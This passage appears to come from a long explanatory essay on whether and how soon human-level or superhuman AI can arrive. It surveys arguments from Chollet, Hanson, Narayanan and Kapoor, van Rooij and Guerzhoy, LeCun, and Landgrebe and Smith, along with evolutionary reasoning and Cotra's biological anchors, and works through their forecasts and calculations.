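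Chollet has since shifted his emphasis. In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a system turns experience into general models. He thinks this ratio has an upper bound and that people are already close to it, so further improvement is like making a nearly round ball rounder. Towell answers that people may be close to the bound only on the kinds of problem that evolution gave them. Predicting a protein's shape, for example, requires relating thousands of parts to one another at once. A person can keep about seven things in mind, and writing the rest down doesn't help much with seeing how they all interact.

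Some of the support for Chollet's claim came from ARC, his own test of reasoning from a few examples, on which people used to do far better than AI. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of a 2026 interview, AI agents have saturated ARC's second version, though Chollet doesn't take this to mean that they have become more intelligent in his sense. According to the same summary, he expects AGI by about 2030 and wants systems that can improve without waiting for human engineers. None of this amounts to retracting his argument against an intelligence explosion, but it fits badly with the 2017 essay's view that superhuman AI would take centuries.

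### Hanson on many firms and many tools

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson found this unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements that different organisations make to their own tools and methods. Firms sell these improvements, copy them from each other and fail to keep them secret. A project that gets ahead in one area still depends on other firms for nearly everything else, so its progress helps them too.

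Hanson argues that one system can gain only a limited lead over the others, and he was still defending that argument in 2023, after ChatGPT had revived the debate. He leaves open how fast the systems might all improve together, and he has long thought that emulated human brains could make the world economy double within months.

MIRI's reply to Chollet gives a partial answer. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. A single mind can beat a large group if the group's members communicate slowly. But this was only a chess game, and Kasparov didn't depend on his opponents for resources, as an AI might for chips and electricity.

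Secrecy is a more practical problem for Hanson's argument, which depends on improvements spreading. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems best at coding and research for internal use. Others thought companies would have to release them for the revenue. If the first group is right, an AI company could pull further ahead of its rivals than Hanson expects.

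### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) focus more on the world around AI systems. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people worried about superintelligence expect capability to lead to power, so they concentrate on keeping control of very capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation decide how much power a capable system gets. For example, an AI might design an excellent drug, but someone would still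 have to make it, test it on patients and get a regulator to approve it.

New abilities also take time to reach people. A review in Jotwell illustrates their account with legal work. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In this account, most of the recent progress in generative AI has been invention, and widespread diffusion is still far off.

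Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some important tasks leave little room for improvement over human performance. Computers can far outperform people at chess because people are limited in how much they can calculate. Much of the error in election forecasts may come from chance, and they expect AI to be at most slightly better than trained forecasters. They make a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

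The claim about elections is plausible, though nobody has measured how much of the error is due to chance. The claim about persuasion has less support. Even the best human persuader can't hold a million separate conversations, each adapted to the listener, so human results are a poor guide to the limit. If both claims are right, they still don't show how much room there is for gains above the human level in mathematics or chip design.

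*AI is not normal technology* agrees that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption can be slow, but objects that a technology can spread slowly and still change human life more than any before it. The argument from diffusion is also weakest for AI research, because an AI company doesn't have to persuade customers or regulators before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their thesis in a September 2025 follow-up. According to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they answer critics and maintain that useful integration takes time even when everyone has access to the tool at once.

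### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Some limits come from mathematics and physics, and would apply to any mind. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose that they double every 1.5 days. If the measurements start with an error of e₀, and the forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E, then the forecast is good for

$$T = 1.5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right) \text{ days}$$

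If the measurements become a thousand times more accurate, the error has to double about ten more times before it reaches E. That adds 15 days, so a forecast that was good for 10 days is now good for 25. Another 15 days would require another thousandfold improvement. The gains are smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow faster.

Many search problems behave the same way. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n yes-or-no choices, so each extra choice doubles the time a computer needs to try every combination.

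| Measurements or computer better by | Extra days of forecast | Extra choices in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5 | about 3 |
| 1,000× | 15 | 10 |
| 1 million× | 30 | 20 |
| 1 billion× | 45 | 30 |

These numbers are a reason to doubt that a superintelligence could predict everything, but they matter less when it competes with people. Nobody can search every possible game of chess, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A city can build flood defences without knowing the date of the next storm. Human institutions face the same limits but are further from them, because their measurements are worse and their calculations are slower, so a machine could reach the limits well before they do.

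Energy also sets a limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's chips use thousands of times more than this for a basic operation, so engineers can still make them much more efficient, but not indefinitely. The same limit applies to brains, which run on about 20 watts, while a one-gigawatt data centre uses fifty million times as much. Human behaviour is also slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that it conveys about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in at least a billion.

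Learning also has a limit. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction behind AIXI, considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Like AIXI, it can't be run on any real computer, because no general procedure can tell which programs will never finish. Even this ideal method couldn't predict a fair coin. But Yudkowsky uses it to argue that there is plenty of room for improvement above the human level, since it would outperform people wherever a short enough program describes what is going on.

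Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, a test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. When r is 0.1, a researcher with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the better researcher is 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or ninefold.

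The ninefold limit partly results from how Luuk defines intelligence. The researcher in the model can choose well, but can't invent a quicker experiment or run a hundred at the same time. The time spent waiting for experiments is harder to avoid. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when experiments were physical and 9.4 when they were digital. Luuk accepts that the limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work. AI research is digital, but a full training run for a large model can still occupy a data centre for months.

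## The view that present methods do not lead there

Some researchers doubt that today's learning systems will reach even human level, however much their developers spend on chips and data. Most of them accept that a machine could in principle match or surpass people, and doubt only that present methods will get there. A few argue that no method can succeed, at least on an ordinary computer.

### One method or every method

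In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts these arguments into five groups by the kind of limit they assert. The table gives an example of each.

| Claim about human-level language | Example | Could a different program succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Gödel's theorems limit what machines can prove, but not what people can understand | No |
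| A computer would take far too long | Working out which facts matter in a new situation is too hard in general | No, unless a rough answer is enough |
| Language models can't learn it from a realistic amount of data | Text alone doesn't teach a model how the world works | Yes |
| Language models can't represent it | A program that looks only at the last few words can't add numbers of any length | Yes |
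| It isn't computation at all | Thinking relies on processes that no ordinary computer carries out | No |

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are about what language models can learn, even when their authors seem to claim something stronger. Such an argument could be right about language models without ruling out progress with other programs or other data.

### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

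The most ambitious argument about learning is mathematical. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that nobody can produce human-like AI from human data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is certain to exist, and the task is to find one.

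In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose half of all behaviours are appropriate, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². A program that behaved appropriately 50.01% of the time would then pass. The learning method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

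Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They count a problem as tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player receives examples, each an n-bit string labelled 0 or 1. The player knows that either some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and has to say which is true.

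The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. Labels can follow a short rule and still look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, much as a message in a good cipher looks random without the key.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
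2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the method on the puzzle's examples many times, and test every program it produces on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run has some chance of finding a program that beats guessing, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. If no program beats guessing, every run will fail. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there can be no fast method for AI-by-Learning. This conclusion assumes that certain famous problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

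Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language or reasoning. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would again require solving a problem they say is intractable.

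### Guerzhoy's reply and what is left of the theorem

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. AI-by-Learning is defined for examples of human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works on examples from any source a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on labels from a cipher.

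He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard test of image recognition. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no computer can learn to label those photographs in a reasonable time, which computers have been doing well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

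Learning works in these cases because the data have structure and the learner is suited to that structure. Photographs contain patterns rather than random dots, and the design of some neural networks makes those patterns easy to find. Human behaviour has structure too. Someone playing chess, for example, nearly always makes a legal move.

Iris van Rooij had already stressed that the examples in the proof can't be completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample them efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes far too little. It still allows examples from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the output.

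A defender could also argue that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper. But the procedure may be easy to learn if the training data include the steps people write down. If the data leave those steps out, the task may become impossible for reasons that don't count against human-level AI. For example, no learner could predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody would expect human-level AI to do so.

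Guerzhoy's objection defeats the claim that the proof rules out human-like AI. He acknowledges that it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. Van Rooij and Guest still called AI systems decoys in an article for psychologists that year, citing the proof as support.

The theorem rules out a fast learning method that works on every efficiently sampled source of examples for which a short enough program exists, but not one that works on human behaviour. It also doesn't establish how much computation learning takes at any particular level of complexity, because intractability describes how quickly that amount grows as n increases.

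Even a valid proof about human-like behaviour would not rule out superhuman AI. A system that designs better drugs than any team of chemists doesn't have to behave like a chemist, and it could learn from experiments instead of copying people. Van Rooij and colleagues ask whether AI can be a good model of the human mind, not whether it can outperform people.

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems would not scale up to situations of human-level complexity. Systems in 2025 and 2026 have taken on much larger tasks than earlier ones, so the prediction looks doubtful if it is about useful performance. It is harder to test if it is about human-likeness, because they take an AI that seems very human-like as a sign that the tests weren't critical enough. The uneven abilities of current systems do support their view that AI works differently from people.

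### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human-level AI needs a world model. This is an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the system acted differently. According to the French magazine Alliancy, he still held in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence.

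Guerzhoy treats LeCun's argument as one about learning. A large enough neural network could in principle represent a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text. LeCun predicted in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a vastly larger language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations within about a year.

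He has also argued that small errors add up. Suppose that each word has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and that the model can never recover. An answer of n words then stays on course with probability

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

If the chance of an error at each word is 0.1%, the chance of an answer with no errors is about 90% for 100 words, 37% for 1,000 words and less than 0.005% for 10,000 words. The arithmetic is right, but models can recover from errors. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A system that does this kind of work can run the code, read the error messages and try again.

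LeCun described what he would build instead in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His system would learn mostly by watching the world, for example on video. It wouldn't try to predict every pixel, because many details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and unimportant. One network, the encoder E, would turn what the system sees into a summary. Another, the predictor P, would estimate what the summary will be after an action a. If x is the present view and y is the view that follows, training reduces the error

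$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

The encoder could bring this error to zero by giving every view the same summary, so training also has to keep the summaries informative. The system would try out sequences of actions in its world model and choose the one with the best predicted result.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models. The approach already has modest successes. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements for robot arms, such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, in laboratories it had never seen. This is evidence that the method works, but V-JEPA 2 can do far fewer things than a language model.

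Progress in programming and mathematics does little to answer LeCun's argument about physical skills. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a model that writes excellent code may still be unable to learn a physical skill that quickly. He objects to a method, and developers could meet his objection by adding a world model to a language model, in which case both sides might claim to have been right.

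### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, reject every method. In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system.
2. Engineers can reproduce such an ability in a computer only if they have an adequate mathematical model of the system.
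3. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can build a computer with human-level intelligence.

The parts of a complex system, the ways they interact and the boundary between the system and its surroundings all keep changing, so its past is a poor sample of its future. If you throw a die often enough, you can estimate from the results how often each number will come up in later throws. You can't predict conversations this way from a record of past ones, because speakers invent words, change the subject and talk about what happened that morning. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can excel at chess, where fixed rules determine what can happen.

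They expected open-ended conversation to remain beyond machines. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was which. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a human character, for the person 73% of the time. The chats lasted only five minutes, so the result doesn't refute a claim about conversation without limits, but it is far from what one would expect from the argument.

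The weakest premise is that engineers need an adequate model of the system. Developers can train a network to take part in a conversation even though nobody has equations that predict how one will go. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the network is itself a mathematical model, and that examples from the past can't prepare it for what is new. But people also learn from the past and cope with new situations well enough, so Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why brains can do this and no program can.

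They are right that complex systems such as economies are very hard to predict, but this limits people as well as machines, as it does with the weather.

Guerzhoy raises a related objection to the view that producing human-level language is intractable for every physical process. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so either this was an extraordinarily unlikely accident or the task isn't intractable. The argument is not conclusive, because a problem can be intractable in general and still have a particular case that nature could solve with enough time. But it does weaken claims that no method can succeed.

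### Self-training without an outside signal

In 2026, the computer scientist Hector Zenil showed that models that learn from their own output lose variety and drift away from the truth as the share of outside data in their training falls towards zero. They therefore can't keep improving without bound.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Its developers collect 1,000 of its answers and train the next version to give each answer as often as it appears in the collection. The share of correct answers might rise to 31% or fall to 29% by chance, but the expected share stays at 30% however often they repeat the process.

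Variety, meanwhile, disappears. Let H be the chance that two answers from the same version differ. After t rounds with N answers each, its expected value is

$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

With 1,000 answers a round, H halves in about 693 rounds. Eventually the model gives the same answer every time, and that answer has only a 30% chance of being correct.

An outside signal changes the result. Suppose a test accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the developers train each new version only on accepted answers. The odds of a correct answer then triple each round, so the expected share of correct answers rises from 30% to about 56%, 79% and 92% over three rounds. The test doesn't have to be perfect, but a wrong answer that always passes would spread faster than the correct answers and eventually replace them.

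Published experiments fit this view. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was strongest where something reliable, such as a proof checker, judges the results, and weakest where a model judges itself. In one study of literary translation, rounds of revision improved style much more than accuracy. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that models which revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and that even systems which rewrite their own code depend on outside tests.

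The recent successes in programming and mathematics don't contradict Zenil's result, because developers can check answers in those fields with tests and proof checkers. The result matters most where checking an answer is slow or experts disagree about it. It also doesn't rule out other methods, and Zenil proposes combining neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the data.

Better tests might not be enough for AI research itself. Chen and colleagues point out that people still choose which problems to work on. This is partly because good research is hard to score, but someone also has to decide what is worth scoring.

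Zhang and colleagues suggest another requirement, introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own workings and the effects of changing them. They draw on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones, and propose that introspection is the threshold for AI. A theorem from the 1930s shows that a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself, so introspection is possible in principle, but they find no evidence that language models can do it.

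AI may not need this ability to improve AI. Human engineers build better models without a full description of their own brains, or even a full understanding of the models. An AI system could do the same by treating its successor as an engineering project, editing files and running experiments.

### An abstraction barrier

Human text contains concepts that people took centuries to develop, such as energy, gene and inflation. A model that learns from this text gets these concepts ready-made. It might become extremely good at combining them without being able to form a new one of similar importance. This limit would be an abstraction barrier. The idea is similar to Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep concepts because they can communicate so little.

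If such a barrier existed, one would expect AI to solve many problems that people have already stated but to open up few new fields. Recent AI-generated proofs and algorithms show that models can produce results that weren't in their training data, but they don't settle whether models can develop new concepts, because a proof can be new and difficult while using only familiar ideas. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before a major discovery, such as relativity, and see whether it could develop the missing concept.

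Genewein and colleagues think AI progress may run into the natural limits of current methods by the end of the decade, but may equally continue without a major obstacle. They also expect models could make up for a shortage of good text by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. Such experience might also help models form new concepts, since people originally formed theirs by dealing with the world. An abstraction barrier would then limit learning from human text, but other kinds of learning might still get past it.

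## What natural evolution shows about the difficulty

As Chalmers argued, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same argument in 1976. He compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people built aircraft. Chalmers puts the argument more formally:

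1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without a miracle.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Evolution produced human-level intelligence in brains, so such intelligence is physically possible. It is harder to infer from this that people can build it before long.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two ways to support that step. The first is to argue that a problem solved by blind search can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it somehow. This requires an independent reason to trust the engineers' ability, and anyone who trusts it enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument. The second is to argue that engineers could run an evolutionary process on a fast enough computer. This claim is more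 specific, so one can estimate how much computation it would take.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Engineers wouldn't have to repeat everything evolution did. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody needs to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore start with the first nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They count neurons because a simulation would have to run the animals' brains to find out which animals do best.

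About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Human brains hardly affect the total, because before farming they contained less than a ten-millionth of these neurons.

The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the level of detail. The crudest models need about one operation a second (an operation is a single step of arithmetic), and the most detailed need about 10¹⁰. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is then

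$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times (1 \text{ to } 10^{10}) = 10^{34} \text{ to } 10^{44} \text{ operations per second}$$

Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ as the lower end, a thousandth of what their least demanding neuron model implies. Both figures were far beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time, which managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful, so a century at that rate would have made them about 10¹⁵ times more powerful.

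A deliberate search could take much less computing power. Evolution keeps producing mutations that are always lethal, and much of natural selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from a greater ability to learn. Engineers could avoid all this, but Shulman and Bostrom have no good way to estimate how much computation that would save. They say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The less demanding simulations would be easy today if it were 25, but still impossible if it were only 5.

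### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Both versions of the argument also assume that human intelligence wasn't a freak result. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where evolution produces human-level intelligence on most planets that have life with one where it does so on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, people would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, because otherwise they wouldn't be there to look. Because of this observation selection effect, we may learn nothing from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

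Whether human evolution is evidence about how hard it is to create intelligence depends on how people should reason about their own existence. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

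Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was only 1%. The probability of heads is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at the room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the final probability of heads is one half.

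Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't change the relative probability that evolved intelligence is common or rare, if the group we reason from is "intelligent beings that evolved". Every member of that group would see that intelligence evolved, whether it is common or rare. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), common intelligence is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as rare intelligence, because there would be that many more planets with observers like us. Even evidence that favoured rare intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference.

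SIA favours the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, rather than as easy as possible. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, and if it usually appeared much sooner, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet with such a long history. But SIA also has some very odd consequences. For example, it turns any nonzero chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us into certainty. A forecast about AI shouldn't depend heavily on a rule like that, so the details of evolutionary history matter.

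### Octopuses and crows

Under SSA, the best evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Our existence guarantees that every step leading to humans happened at least once on Earth, but not that anything similar happened in other lines of descent.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Learning and tool use therefore can't be extraordinarily hard to evolve once simple nervous systems exist.

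This evidence doesn't show how hard the first nervous systems were to evolve, because these animals all inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made intelligence possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lines of descent, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins already present in the common ancestor.

Another gap is that improving the kind of intelligence octopuses or crows have may not lead to human-level intelligence. Similarly, a chess program beats every human player, but nobody can turn it into a scientist by improving its chess.

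Finally, human-level intelligence appeared only once. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second. People drove their closest relatives to extinction and took over the role of dominant tool user. But the intelligence of octopuses and crows still doesn't show whether the last step to human level was easy.

### What the timing shows

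The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the date at which people appeared that most planets like Earth probably never produce anything like us. We have no reason to expect the typical time that intelligence takes to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared earlier, so it is probably much longer than a planet stays habitable.

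The same reasoning limits the number of very unlikely steps. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If intelligence needs n hard steps in order, the chance of completing them within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth may remain habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, and people appeared after about 4.4 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears at least this early is

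$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n = 0.8^n$$

| Number of hard steps | Share of such planets with intelligence this early |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom take the figure for seven steps from Robin Hanson and conclude that evolution can't have needed hundreds of hard steps. Under the model, more than one hard step is also very unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. This is encouraging for AI because it means evolution didn't need a long series of lucky accidents to get from an ape's brain to ours.

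But the formula no longer includes the difficulty of the steps. Hanson illustrates why with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks. If we hear only about burglars who succeed, a lock that normally takes 100 hours seems to take about as long as one that normally takes ten. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would look the same. The timing therefore limits how many hard steps there were, but any one of them could still have been almost impossible.

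An improbable step in evolution matters to AI only if engineers have to repeat it. If the first cells were a freak accident, that doesn't make it harder to build a computer. Artificial neural networks provide evidence that Shulman and Bostrom didn't have in 2012. Because we exist, we were bound to find that human brains had evolved, however unlikely that was, but nothing guaranteed that networks of simple artificial neurons would learn to write working programs. Their success makes it less likely that the basic ability to learn depends on some extremely rare design, though other parts of human intelligence may be harder to reproduce.

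### Cotra's biological anchors

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when computers could match that number. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation needed to train a system that would transform the economy. She treated the human brain as a "proof of concept", in the words of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Nobody knows which biological process corresponds to training, so she used six reference points, or anchors, which gave widely different estimates.

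**A human lifetime.** Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which adds up to about 10²⁴ by the age of 32, or after about a billion seconds. Engineers might use computation better or worse than brains do, so she compared evolved systems with designed ones, as the blogger Scott Alexander describes in his review *Biological Anchors*, and settled on about 1,000 times the lifetime figure. She then gave less weight to amounts that companies could already afford, because they would probably have built such a system already, and ended up with a median of about 10²⁸. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, she gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

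Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems have performed about 10⁴¹ operations since the first neurons appeared. She thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation would be enough with 2020 methods, given suitable data and training environments.

The two estimates differ so much because a child's brain begins with everything that evolution has built into it. The lifetime anchor counts almost none of the computation evolution needed to produce that inheritance, while the evolution anchor counts all of it. The instructions a child inherits are fairly compact, since the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, but compact instructions can still be very hard to find.

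Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that she had been roughly right about spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI suggest that it triples each year. Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year with her figures and 10.7-fold with Epoch AI's. After ten years, the faster rate gives about 50,000 times as much effective compute as the slower one. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on the algorithmic part of her model.

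Cotra's critics were right about different things. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weak assumptions, and named algorithmic progress as one of them. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such approach had appeared by early 2026, but credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for numbers nobody knew precisely.

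The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the predicted date. No one has tested the biological part of the model, because that would require comparing the anchors with the training compute of a finished human-level system.

Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 by 2022. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That evidence is about how much AI speeds up AI research and has nothing to do with brains or evolution. She also said that the debate most urgently needs more and better evidence.

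### How far away 10⁴¹ operations is

The evolution estimate is easy to reproduce. Nervous systems have existed for up to 10⁹ years, and a year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. If all the animals alive at one time perform 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations a second, the total is

$$10^{9} \times (3 \times 10^{7}) \times (10^{24} \text{ to } 10^{25}) = 3 \times 10^{40} \text{ to } 3 \times 10^{41}$$

or about 10⁴¹. Cotra got her 10²⁵ from tiny worms called nematodes, with about 10²¹ animals performing 10⁴ operations a second each. Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count gives the same number if each neuron needs one operation a second. With their most detailed neuron model, the total would be ten billion times larger.

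Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, converted the energy that Earth has received from the Sun into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their estimate is a draft, and it depends on how many operations a brain performs, which is very uncertain.

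Now take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2025. Evolution used 2 × 10¹⁴ times as much. If computation grows by a factor g each year, the gap closes in

$$t = \frac{\log(2 \times 10^{14})}{\log g} \text{ years}$$

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to reach 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computation | 4× | about 24 |
| Effective compute | 10× | about 14 |
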